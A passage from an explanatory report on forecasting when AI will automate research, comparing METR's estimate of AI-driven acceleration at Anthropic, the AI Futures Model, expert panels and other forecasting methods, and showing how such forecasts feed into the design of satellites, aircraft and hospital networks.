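The weakest input is the present uplift. A METR study found it to be between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic staff reported an average of 4 in a survey. With the other two values unchanged, a present uplift of 1.04 gives a date of about April 2030, and an uplift of 4 gives September 2027.

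All three methods gave similar dates, which the team found somewhat encouraging. But the methods share the rest of the model's equations, so their agreement does not test the model's predictions for the period after coding is automated.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Later in 2026, METR tried to measure how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, from August to October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models.

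The main public measure of the acceleration is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

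Outsiders cannot check the 80 per cent. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors may like fast progress, but during the same weeks Anthropic's chief executive was calling on the industry to slow down, and METR depends on donations, not on fees from AI companies. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague reviewed that member's work.

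The 1.9 figure depends on the choice of data. Other reasonable analyses gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

Released models alone do not show a doubling in the rate of progress. The best score on the public index has stayed on the same straight line since September 2024. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic's released models could fit a single jump when its Mythos model arrived, with no change in the rate of progress, but he argues that the unreleased models rule this out. The LessWrong user dprkay (2026) replotted the data in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate also fitted well. That would still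 be an acceleration, but less than a doubling.

AI progress can also accelerate for reasons other than AI doing research. Epoch AI traced the earlier speed-up to the arrival of reasoning models. METR thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025.

If AI has doubled the pace, it must be helping researchers far more than twofold. Cotra, who works at METR but was not part of the project, explains why in three steps:

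1. Capability grows through better software and through more computing power. If software accounts for half the growth and computing power keeps its old pace, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total. If it accounts for two thirds, the factor is 2.5.
2. Software research needs both labour and chips for experiments. If they matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up in software. Cotra takes a speed-up of two to three, which requires four to nine times as much labour.
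3. After months of faster progress, the easy improvements have gone, so the figure today may be about ten.

Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12. This agrees with Cotra's estimate, but people often overestimate how much a tool helps them. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. This finding is compatible with a large uplift only if people still direct the work and AI does most of the rest.

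### Filtering the simulations

Five days after METR's report, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimated that AI alone had raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical level. Simple arithmetic gives about the same figure. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone would raise it to 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72 times. The update put the AI-driven speed-up five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

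Less than three months earlier, the AI Futures Model had put the probability of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November 2026 below 4 per cent, even with Kokotajlo's parameters, the team's most aggressive. Other forecasters had also expected less. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year.

The team responded by filtering its simulations, each of which draws a value for every parameter from the forecaster's range and runs the model forward. The team did not change the equations or ranges, but kept only the runs in which AI's speed-up in November 2026 matched 1.7. In those runs, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 made the date later, because it favoured runs in which the speed-up grew less steeply.

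The team compared this with simpler extrapolations:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, filtered on 1.7 | February 2027 |
| Research taste extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Growing effect of each ECI point on research | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks automated | late 2027 |
| Researchers' own reports of uplift | mid-2028 |

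Every member of the team now thinks a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. In August, Lifland's median forecast for an Automated Coder, an easier milestone, was 2030.

Most of these methods depend on information from Anthropic, so they are less independent than the table's five rows suggest. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the team moved in the right direction but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent.

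Filtering on 1.7 also treats an uncertain estimate as exact. If METR's lower figure of 1.3 is right and AI's share is still 80 per cent, AI's speed-up is only 1.24. Using the figure of 1.4 for all developers gives 1.32. Neither result would have surprised Greenblatt much.

How far to believe the new figure depends on how much one trusted the old forecast. Suppose METR's method would produce a result this high 80 per cent of the time if the speed-up really were 1.7 or more, and 10 per cent of the time if it were not. Someone who fully trusted the model's 4 per cent would then raise it to

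(0.04 × 0.8) / (0.04 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 25 per cent.

To go much higher, a forecaster needs either other evidence or a reason to think that the 4 per cent was wrong. The team had both, including the trends in the table. But any reason to distrust the 4 per cent also applies to February 2027, because both came from the same equations and parameter ranges. Lifland and colleagues considered changing the parameters and the equations, but could not firmly conclude which were wrong.

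### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

By contrast, Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that in October Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal capability index had risen steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. Google DeepMind's new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

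In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The October figures seem to conflict with this and deserve more weight than a remark in an interview, but the two may be compatible. In most feedback models, progress slows unless research effort keeps growing, so AI could be supplying the extra effort that keeps progress steady. A flat growth rate therefore does not rule out feedback, but it counts against feedback strong enough to double the pace.

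OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company's agents completed, unaided, an estimated 46 per cent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Success ranged from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users.

These figures show fast improvement, but they do not easily support Cotra's tenfold uplift. By the formula in Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, a tenfold increase in output requires AI to take over between 54 and 90 per cent of all tasks, including long ones. OpenAI's 46 per cent covers short tasks that researchers chose to delegate. However, OpenAI's figure may not apply to Anthropic, and an agent that fails half the time can still save a researcher time if its failures are easy to spot.

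Naam used the figures from both companies to criticise *AI 2027*. At 80 per cent success, the tasks in the scenario were 111 times as long as those OpenAI's agents managed on real work and 114 times as long as those Google's managed. This is a stronger objection to the scenario than to the team's latest forecasts, which rely less on time horizons and more on measured speed-ups. Anthropic could be an exception, but it has not published comparable data, as Naam wants it to. A count of completed tasks by length and type would let outsiders test METR's conclusion without the redacted material.

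### One surprise and a twelve-year forecast

A surprise can mean that a model has the wrong parameter values or the wrong equations. In the worked model of AI capability, even if AI does all the research from the beginning, research effort after one year is only 1.38 times its original level. A measured value of 1.7 would rule out every run, and the modeller would need a different equation. The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, so some combination of them can match almost any single figure. Some of its runs produce a speed-up of 1.7, but the causes in those runs may not be the ones at work in Anthropic.

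The team's revisions give a rough idea of how large the structural uncertainty is. With median parameters, the December 2025 rebuild moved the coding milestone about five years later, to the end of 2031. Eleven months after that, filtering on one measurement brought an even harder milestone back to February 2027. Changing the equations or the evidence can therefore move a date about five years in either direction within a year. In August, Lifland gave a 10 per cent chance of an Automated Coder before June 2027 and a 10 per cent chance of none by October 2070. That range still looks reasonable after November but his median does not, so a designer should ask for the range.

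A Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive within the service life of a satellite that retires in 2040, whether it came in 2027 or 2032. AI's capabilities in the satellite's last years depend less on that date than on what happens afterwards, including how far chips, electricity and regulation hold progress back. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but the satellite's designers need a forecast for the next fourteen years. As with World3, growth so far provides little evidence about the limits that might end it.

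The filtered forecast can be tested soon. In half of the surviving runs, a Superhuman AI Researcher appears by February 2027. If none has appeared by the end of that year, and nobody has deliberately slowed development, forecasters will need to reconsider the equations or METR's estimate. If one does appear, the model's account of how research speeds up will have passed a hard test, but its forecasts for the late 2030s will still depend on limits that nobody has yet observed.

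## Why do expert panels and feedback models disagree, and can they be combined?

In spring 2026 the median LEAP expert, assuming that AGI would arrive this century, placed it in 2050. The feedback models give much earlier dates. GATE gives 2034, METR's simpler model predicts that AI will be able to do nearly all AI research in 2032, and by November the AI Futures team expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model first gave dates in the 2040s, but with recent data on computing power and algorithms it gives the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*. The gap between the panel and the models is about 16 to 23 years. Allowing for the chance that AGI does not arrive this century moves the panel's date to about 2057.

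### Where the gap comes from

Part of the disagreement comes from definitions. Most of the models estimate when AI will automate coding or research inside an AI company. LEAP defines AGI as an affordable product that covers nearly all non-physical work, which should come later. How much later depends on what one believes about feedback. In December 2025 Lifland gave a 60 per cent chance that superintelligence would follow an Automated Coder within three years. On that view, using LEAP's definition adds only a few years to the models' dates.

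The panel evidently expects a longer wait, since its median expert forecast that AI would reach an eight-hour METR time horizon at 80 per cent success in 2030, and AGI twenty years later. Kokotajlo's threshold for an Automated Coder is one working year, or about 2,000 hours, which is eight doublings beyond eight hours. Eight doublings would take under three years at four months each, and under five years at seven months each. Most of the panel's twenty-year gap must therefore allow for slower growth in the time horizon, or for abilities that other occupations need but METR's tasks do not test.

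The experts also expected the first step to take longer. The longest 80 per cent time horizon was about three hours in May 2026. At four to seven months per doubling, it would reach eight hours by early 2027, about three years before the panel's date.

Old surveys can make the gap look larger than it is, as the 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys shows. LEAP's answers are more recent, from April and May 2026. Using the AI Futures team's April forecasts instead of its November ones narrows the gap by only about one to three years.

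The choice of forecasters made little difference within LEAP, where the superforecasters' date for AGI was 2047 and the experts' was 2050. But model builders are self-selected, and people who think feedback is unimportant are unlikely to build models of it. Metaculus forecasters are also self-selected, and Sarma and colleagues put the Metaculus median at about 2033 in early 2026.

People also hold different beliefs about the same quantities. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will arrive. Putting different people's estimates into the same model is one way to measure the effect of these beliefs.

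### One model, three sets of inputs

Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute did this with the Direct Approach, a model that Epoch AI released in May 2023. Like Cotra's biological anchors, it estimates how much computation transformative AI needs, but it bases the estimate on scaling laws, the regular relationship between training computation and performance, instead of on the brain. The other inputs came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months forecasting catastrophic risks and trying to persuade one another. About a third of the experts who answered the relevant questions specialised in neither AI nor existential risk.

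The tournament had asked how much the largest AI experiment would cost in 2024, 2030 and 2050, and how much more efficiently algorithms would learn to classify images by 2024 and 2030. Hadshar converted the answers into yearly rates and left the model's other inputs at Epoch AI's values. The results below are averages of five runs:

| | Epoch AI | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | 1.6 to 4.5 times | 1.4 to 1.7 times | 1.2 to 1.6 times |
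| Cost of the largest training run | $60 million | $60 million | $35 million |
| Yearly growth in that cost | 34 to 91% | 6 to 20% | 6 to 11% |
| Model's median year for transformative AI | 2036 | 2052 | 2065 |
| Model's probability by 2070 | 76% | 65% | 53% |
| Forecasters' direct answer for 2070 | n/a | 16% | 3.75% |

Changing three inputs moved the median by 16 years for the experts and 29 for the superforecasters, about as much as the gap between LEAP and the feedback models. Spending growth had the largest effect, closely followed by algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's ranges are 80 per cent intervals and the forecasters' are 90 per cent intervals, so they are not strictly comparable. In one place, Hadshar also gives a higher range for Epoch AI's estimate of algorithmic progress, 2.2 to 5.6 times.

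Some forecasters had pointed out that the cost of the largest training runs had stayed near $10 million for several years. Others doubted that the efficiency of image classifiers, which had risen 44-fold in seven years, could keep growing that fast. The forecasters' inputs now look too low. At the superforecasters' rates, spending of $35 million would grow to between $175 million and $530 million by 2050, while four technology companies already invest more than $300 billion a year in AI infrastructure. Algorithms have recently improved about threefold a year, which is within Epoch AI's range and above both groups' ranges. However, Epoch AI had the advantage of drawing on research that appeared after the tournament closed.

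Even when the model used the superforecasters' own inputs, its probability of transformative AI for 2070 was 14 times their direct answer, and with the experts' inputs it was four times theirs. Different definitions may explain some of the gap. The direct question counted AI as transformative only if world output in some year exceeded its previous peak by more than 15 per cent, whereas the model estimates when developers could train a capable enough system. The forecasters may also have doubted that enough computation would produce such a system, or may not have noticed what their answers about spending and algorithms implied. The organisers of a future tournament could find out by showing each forecaster the model's result for their own inputs and asking which step they reject.

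### Disagreement about AI and about the economy

A larger study separates beliefs about AI's abilities from beliefs about its economic effects. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI professionals from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Respondents assigned probabilities to scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, then forecast the US economy in 2030 and 2050, both overall and under each scenario.

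The economists gave an average probability of 14 per cent to the rapid scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. Their median forecast for economic growth in the late 2040s was 3.5 per cent a year under that scenario, compared with 2.5 per cent overall. The superforecasters' median for the rapid scenario was 4 per cent and the AI professionals' was 5.3 per cent. No group expected growth close to the 30 per cent that some economists have discussed.

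Karger and colleagues then split the variance of the pooled forecasts into four parts. These are the shares for the economists' forecasts of growth up to 2030:

| | Each forecaster's own uncertainty | Disagreement between forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| About growth within a scenario | 78.7% | 16.1% |
| About which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 0.3% |

The economists therefore disagreed far more about what a given level of AI would do to growth than about how fast AI would progress. Most of the variance came from each economist's own uncertainty. The other groups showed the same pattern. For growth in 2050, disagreement about growth within a given scenario made up 19 per cent of the variance among economists, 31 per cent among AI professionals and 18 per cent among superforecasters. Disagreement about how likely the scenarios were made up less than half a per cent in each group. By contrast,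 Cunningham argued in 2025 that forecasters mainly disagree about AI and largely agree about the economics.

Part of the result comes from how the calculation treats the scenarios. It compares rapid progress with slow and moderate progress combined, although the economists disagreed most about slow progress, with the middle half of them giving it probabilities between 17 and 60 per cent. This hardly matters for 2030, because their median growth forecasts for slow and moderate progress differ by only 0.6 percentage points. The problem is more serious for the 2050 results, because the scenarios describe AI in 2030. Two economists who agree about 2030 but expect different progress over the following twenty years will appear to disagree about economics.

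The result also depends on how much the respondents thought rapid progress would matter. If rapid progress adds one percentage point to growth, a forecaster who gives it a 5 per cent chance and one who gives it 20 per cent will differ by only 0.15 points in their growth forecasts. If it adds 27 points, they will differ by about four. People who expect AI to transform the economy therefore have much more reason to argue about how likely rapid progress is. For the hospital's staffing in 2038, though, the study suggests that a better forecast of AI's abilities would settle little of the disagreement among economists.

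### Putting judgement into a model

Many of the feedback models already combine judgement with simulation, because people supply the range from which the computer draws each parameter's value. The draws should reflect any links between parameters. The AI Futures team, for example, assumed that if AI's coding ability improves quickly, its research taste probably will too.

When several experts supply a model's inputs, it is better to run the model once for each expert and pool the results than to pool the inputs first. Suppose two experts disagree about *a*, the share of research effort that grows with AI in the worked model of AI capability. One says 0 and the other says 0.3. Running the model with their average, 0.15, gives a capability of about 16 in year 12. Running it once for each expert gives 7.8 and 83, with an average of 45. Averaging the inputs produces a future that neither expert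 believes in and hides the possibility of very fast growth. Hadshar's study pooled the inputs, using each group's median answers. Neither method corrects errors in the model's equations.

A modeller can also adjust a model's output by judgement. Gruetzemacher (2019), in *A Holistic Framework for Forecasting Transformative AI*, considers this a powerful technique when uncertainty is high, as long as forecasters try to counter their own biases. The AI Futures team publishes its forecasts both before and after adjustment. In December 2025 both of its forecasters, Lifland and Kokotajlo, moved their medians later. Lifland also moved his 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. Kokotajlo moved his median partly out of caution, although his intuition favoured earlier dates than the model's.

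Lifland had similarly adjusted the forecast from the team's previous model, from December 2028 to 2030, and in December 2025 thought the later date looked more accurate. Less than a year later, the team expected an even harder milestone in 2027. The evidence since December 2025 has favoured earlier dates, while both forecasters had adjusted towards later ones. Modellers may also keep adjusting until the result matches what they already expected. If they publish the original result and a reason for each change, others can later check whether the adjustments helped.

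### Shared diagrams and linked events

In group model building, experts help design the model itself. They list the quantities that matter, draw causal arrows between them and debate each arrow. A modeller then turns the diagram into equations. For the hospital's network product, a regulator could add a loop in which accidents delay approval.

Fuzzy cognitive mapping is a simpler way to make such a diagram computable. Each concept has a value between 0 and 1, and each arrow has a weight. If "AI accidents" has a value of 0.5 and its arrow to "speed of approval" has a weight of −0.6, it contributes −0.3 to "speed of approval" at the next step. The computer adds up the contributions to each concept, converts each total back to a value between 0 and 1, and repeats. Gruetzemacher notes that analysts can build these maps from workshops, panels or interviews, and can weight experts by confidence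 in their judgement. But the steps do not correspond to months or years, so the map might show that approval will slow down without showing when. A group can also agree on an arrow that nobody has evidence for.

Cross-impact analysis links events. Experts give each event a probability, then estimate how much its occurrence would change the probability of the others. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that a capable network agent exists by 2036. If it does, the chance of approval by 2038 is 50 per cent, and if it does not, 5 per cent. The overall chance of approval is

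0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 32 per cent.

An expert who accepts the two conditional figures but separately gives approval a 55 per cent chance has made a mistake, because those figures imply a chance of at most 50 per cent, whatever probability the expert gives the agent.

The number of estimates grows quickly as events are added. Gruetzemacher describes a system called INTERAX that used close to 500 experts to maintain a list of about 100 possible events. With 100 events, there are 9,900 possible effects of one event on another to estimate. Even a complete set of these estimates would miss effects that depend on a combination of events, such as an approval that requires both a capable agent and a supplier willing to accept liability.

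### Conditional questions

An organiser can also ask a panel about quantities inside a model, such as how much faster software research would go if an AI company had unlimited coding labour but no more chips. The AI Futures team's range for this is very wide, so even a rough answer from people who run software research experiments would be useful. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional questions about investment and policy too, because decision-makers cannot tell from a 20 per cent chance of an event how their actions would change that chance.

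Many of the conditions never come true, so nobody can score the forecasts that depend on them. A condition can also imply more than the organiser intended. Karger and colleagues caution that a world with rapid AI progress probably differs from one with slow progress in other ways, so the difference between two conditional forecasts is not purely the effect of AI. Similarly, a government might limit electricity for data centres because AI was advancing alarmingly fast. Experts could then forecast more capable AI with the limit than without it, even if they thought the limit would slow AI down. The organiser should therefore state in the question why the limit was imposed, such as a drought that cut hydroelectric power.

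The answers also have to be consistent with each other. Karger and colleagues asked respondents to reconsider forecasts that contradicted each other, but still had to leave some out of the decomposition because they implied a negative variance, which is impossible.

Questions that resolve soon are the most useful. Kokotajlo would like a careful study of coding uplift every six months. A panel could forecast the next result and receive a score within the year, and modellers could put the measured value straight into their equations.

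### Gruetzemacher's framework

Gruetzemacher objects to AI forecasts that consist only of dates, and proposes a framework that joins forecasts with scenarios. Its central method, judgmental distillation mapping, produces a network of typically six to twenty technologies:

1. Forecasters gather historical data, statistical forecasts, expert opinion and scenarios.
2. They use surveys, Delphi panels or prediction markets to get a probability distribution for the date of each technology that is close enough to forecast directly.
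3. Experts judge how more distant technologies depend on these.
4. A simulation draws dates for the early technologies and calculates dates for the later ones.
5. Planners add political, social and economic factors in a few scenarios, while the forecasters use what they have learned to prepare the next round, perhaps a year later.

Suppose the satellite's planning software needs a small, capable AI model and a radiation-resistant chip that can run it, and each has an even chance of existing by 2034. If the two are independent, the chance that both will exist by then is one in four. Someone who estimated a single date for the whole system could easily overlook this.

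The method needs many experts and a skilled team, and the team's judgement affects how it divides up the problem and merges the answers. Gruetzemacher illustrates the map with randomly chosen dates, so the example shows what the output would look like but not whether it would be accurate. If the arrows run only from earlier technologies to later ones, the map also leaves out the loop in which AI speeds up AI research.

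### When agreement is weak evidence

Experts can consider factors that the models have no equations for, such as a war over chip factories or LeCun's doubts about language models. People who use a model have to face what their own numbers imply, as the superforecasters' two probabilities for 2070 illustrate. Critics can also change one assumption in a model and see how far the forecast date moves, which is rarely possible with an expert's overall judgement.

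A model that uses experts' numbers is not independent evidence for what those experts believe. With the tournament experts' inputs, the Direct Approach gave 2052, close to LEAP's 2050. The match does little to confirm LEAP's date, because the model's estimates of spending and algorithmic progress came from a similar group of experts. Averaging two equally accurate forecasts reduces the typical error by 29 per cent if their errors are independent, but by only 5 per cent if the errors have a correlation of 0.8.

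Sarma and colleagues regard the recent shift towards earlier dates as a stronger signal because it appears in surveys, prediction markets and models. But survey respondents, traders and modellers all react to the same new AI systems, and several of the models share an estimate of the computation that AGI needs. If recent progress turns out to be misleading, all three sources could be wrong together.

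If a panel and a model still disagree once they use the same definition, a planner should average their probabilities of arrival by each year rather than their predicted dates. The midpoint between 2032 and 2050 is 2041, which may not be especially likely under either forecast. If the model gives a capability an 80 per cent chance of arriving by 2039 and the panel gives it 20 per cent, equal weights produce 50 per cent, and giving the panel three times the model's weight produces 35 per cent. The planner has to choose the weights by judgement and can vary them between questions. The model should get more weight for software capability, where panels' predicted dates have recently been too late, than for regulatory approval, which most of the models leave out.

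## Where do forecasts enter the design of a long-lived system?

A forecast such as a 35 per cent chance of some AI capability by 2039 helps designers only if a different number would lead them to build something different. In a satellite, an aircraft or a hospital network, six architectural choices depend on future AI, and each needs a forecast of a different quantity. Each choice also has a deadline after which it is expensive to reverse, and that deadline can fall ten years or more before the date the forecast is for.

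| Choice | What to forecast | When designers need the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power, electricity and cooling held in reserve | Memory, memory bandwidth and watts that a capable enough AI will need | Before fixing the power and cooling budgets |
| Sensors and data recording | Which inputs future models will use, and how much past data they will need | Before fixing mounts and wiring; for recording, before operation starts |
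| Interface between the AI and the rest | How often a better model will appear, and from how many suppliers | Before suppliers start building to the interface |
| Division of work between people and machines | Success rate on the actual job without supervision | Before fixing cockpits, control rooms and permissions |
| On-board or remote processing | How far small models will lag behind those in data centres | Before fixing the processor and the communication link |
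| Route to re-certification | How often the AI will change, and what future standards will allow | Before the first certification |

### Computing power, cooling and sensors

In 2019 Tesla introduced HW3, a computer for its self-driving software. *Tesla HW3* (Schock, 2026) reports that Elon Musk admitted to shareholders that HW3 is not good enough for unsupervised driving. HW3's memory bandwidth, the rate at which the processor can read from memory, is an eighth of that in Tesla's current computer, AI4. Musk said it should have been a third of AI4's, and blamed a fault in a controller. A processor that calculates faster than it can fetch data is idle much of the time, so designers have to forecast bandwidth needs separately from calculating speed.

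Musk promised hardware upgrades in April 2026. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* that Tesla skipped a shareholder question about them in October. Schock now considers the plan practically dead.

The F-35 fighter needs more cooling than its designers planned for. It cools its electronics partly with compressed air from the engine. According to testimony from the programme's head, quoted by TWZ, the original specification allowed 15 kilowatts for this, with some margin for growth. Demand exceeded the plan before initial development had ended, so the engine runs hotter and wears out sooner. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US federal programmes, says the latest upgrades need more power and cooling than anticipated. Without a better engine, the extra heat could add $38 billion to maintenance costs, according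 to a GAO estimate reported by Defense News (2023). Most of these upgrades are sensors, weapons and electronic warfare equipment, but an AI processor would draw on the same power and cooling.

A forecast of the F-35's cooling needs would have been most valuable before engineers fixed the engine's design. A paper in *Defense Acquisition Research Journal #109* notes that when officials formalised the upgrades in 2013, a redesign would already have caused significant costs and delays, so they accepted the extra wear on the engine instead. Defense-Aerospace's *Pentagon Narrows F-35 Upgrades to Stabilize Schedule as Costs and Shortages Rise* reports that the programme has since dropped functions that lack power and cooling from the upgrades planned up to 2031.

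Sensors can be as hard to change as processors. The Chinese motoring site 新浪汽车 (Sina Auto), in *HW3老车主体验满血FSD有戏了* (2026), describes how hobbyists fitted the newer Tesla computer to a 2022 car. Adapters let them keep the camera cables, but every camera needed replacing, because the old ones have 1.2 megapixels and the newer system uses 5. Installing cables that can carry more data than the first sensors produce is therefore a cheap way to prepare a car or a hospital for better sensors. Nobody can change a satellite's cameras after launch, so its designers have to forecast which inputs a planning AI will use in 2036.

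Data recording needs the longest lead time. If the hospital wants an AI in 2036 to learn from ten years of network faults, it has to start recording them in 2026, along with what the staff did and why. Future models may learn from far fewer examples, in which case the hospital will have paid for storage it did not need. But if they still need many examples and the hospital has not kept these records, it will not be able to recover the missing years.

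### Interfaces, staff and certification

The US Air Force is testing uncrewed aircraft that will fly alongside crewed fighters. It owns a standard for connecting mission software to them, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA). Defense One's *Flight tests validate mix-and-match approach to robot-wingman autonomy* (2026) reports that the service has combined RTX Collins software with a General Atomics aircraft, and Shield AI software with an Anduril aircraft. In the Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem*, officials present this as proof that the service can separate the software from the vehicle.

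The tests are good evidence that two suppliers and two aircraft makers can work to one standard. But each supplier's software flew on only one type of aircraft, so the tests did not demonstrate a swap. Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)* says a swap takes hours instead of months. The Air Force could test that claim by flying both suppliers' software on both aircraft.

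The value of a standard interface depends on how often the AI will change. A satellite operator who expects one better model in fourteen years can tailor the connection to a single supplier, but one who expects twenty should prefer a standard interface, even if it reduces performance somewhat. The interface must also leave room for new abilities. If it accepts only a short list of preset commands, a model that could plan a week of observations won't be able to carry out the plan.

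Designers need a forecast of how reliably an AI will do the actual job to decide how to divide the work between people and machines. If an AI makes 100 changes a week to the hospital's network, staff will have 20 failures to find and repair at a success rate of 80 per cent, and one at 99 per cent. The hospital can wait until the 2030s to decide how many people it needs for those repairs. It has to decide much sooner which changes an AI will be allowed to make to the network, and how a person can stop a change. An aircraft maker has less freedom to wait, because a cockpit designed for two pilots is hard to convert for one.

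The choice between on-board and remote processing depends on how far small models lag behind large ones. Suppose the best model that runs on the satellite's 200 watts is always three years behind the best in a data centre. If the METR time horizon doubles every seven months, as an older estimate has it, the remote model could handle tasks about 35 times as long. That would justify a better radio link for planning, which can wait for an answer, but the link would not help avoid a collision if the satellite is out of contact. If the lag is only six months, the remote model could handle tasks less than twice as long, and the designers might do better to spend the money on the on-board processor.

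Certification can cancel the benefit of fast progress. If suppliers release a better model every six months and approval takes nine, the hospital will never run the latest one. The system's designers could put a simple, fixed program between the AI and the network to block dangerous changes. A regulator might then certify that program thoroughly and require only a short test of each new model. Before submitting the first version for approval, the hospital needs to forecast whether regulators will accept this arrangement.

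### Recording a forecast in SV-9

The US military's architecture framework, DoDAF, is a set of standard diagrams and tables for describing a system. One of them, the Systems Technology and Skills Forecast or SV-9, links expected technologies to time periods and parts of the system. According to the Department of War's *SV-9*, it should contain predictions of when hardware and software will be available, a confidence factor for each prediction, and an assessment of their effect on the architecture. It also covers the skills people will need.

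The following extract is invented. It assumes that the satellite will launch in 2029 and that its designers can wait until 2028 to choose the exact processor. The percentages are probabilities.

| System element | By 2028 | By 2032 | By 2036 | Effect on the architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning AI on 200 watts | Plans one day; staff approve each plan (90%) | Plans three days; staff check samples (75%) | Plans a week without ground staff (70%) | Reserve 200 watts until 2040; accept new models by radio |
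| Radiation-resistant processor | Reads 400 gigabytes a second from memory (60%) | No effect after launch | No effect after launch | Keep a slower chip as a fallback until 2028 |
| Ground staff | Can plan observations (95%) | Can audit AI plans (80%) | Can investigate rare failures (65%) | Record every plan and the reasons for it |

This format lets engineers see which forecasts affect which parts. For example, better processors in 2032 will not help this satellite, but better software will. A companion view, described in the Department of War's *StdV-2*, lists expected changes in standards for the same periods. The hospital could use it to track the rules for re-certification.

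The official description gives 6, 12 and 18 months as typical intervals, far shorter than the life of a satellite. Architects can choose longer ones, since the intervals are supposed to match the system's upgrade plan. But even 18 months is a long time in AI, because the METR time horizon would grow 32-fold in that time at its latest doubling time of 3.6 months. Designers should therefore revise the table more often than its columns suggest. The format also doesn't specify where the confidence factors come from, so readers can't tell from the table whether a factor was guessed or calculated.

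Fazzini and Herber (2026), in *Development of a Structured Approach for Establishing Mission Engineering Requirements*, note that the Unified Architecture Framework has succeeded DoDAF. The newer standard also includes roadmaps among its views, so designers who adopt it still need the same forecasts.

### From a roadmap to a design target

A technology roadmap links a company's current products to the ones it wants to make and identifies the technologies it needs to make them. Olivier de Weck, an engineering professor at MIT, developed a quantitative version while working at Airbus in 2017 and 2018. He told MIT News that the company used it to draw up more than 40 roadmaps, including one for a hydrogen airliner then planned for 2035.

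Planners answer four questions in De Weck's method. They answer "Where are we today?" with the current values of their figures of merit and a comparison with competitors. They study trends and limits to answer "Where could we go?" To answer "Where should we go?", they use scenarios and estimate what each technology would be worth in them. They answer "Where are we going?" by choosing which research projects to fund. MIT's guide to the method lists expert opinion, patent analysis and company strategy among the inputs. Another input is a dependency structure matrix, a square table that marks which technologies rely on which others.

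*Staircase to Utopia* (de Weck, 2019) gives the example of a solar-powered aircraft that stays in the air for more than a year. The plan was to raise its battery's life from 100 to 500 charge-discharge cycles by 2025, fly a demonstrator for 365 days by 2027 and offer a 500-day aircraft by 2030. The battery charges by day and drains by night, so the goal of flying for 500 days sets a target of about 500 cycles for the battery.

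The trend then shows whether the target is realistic. Going from 100 cycles to 500 in six years requires 31 per cent growth a year. If batteries had been improving by only 15 per cent a year, they would reach 365 cycles in about 2029, two years too late for the demonstrator. The planners would have to fund extra battery research, find a partner or postpone the flight. De Weck's plan included a partner with expertise in lithium batteries.

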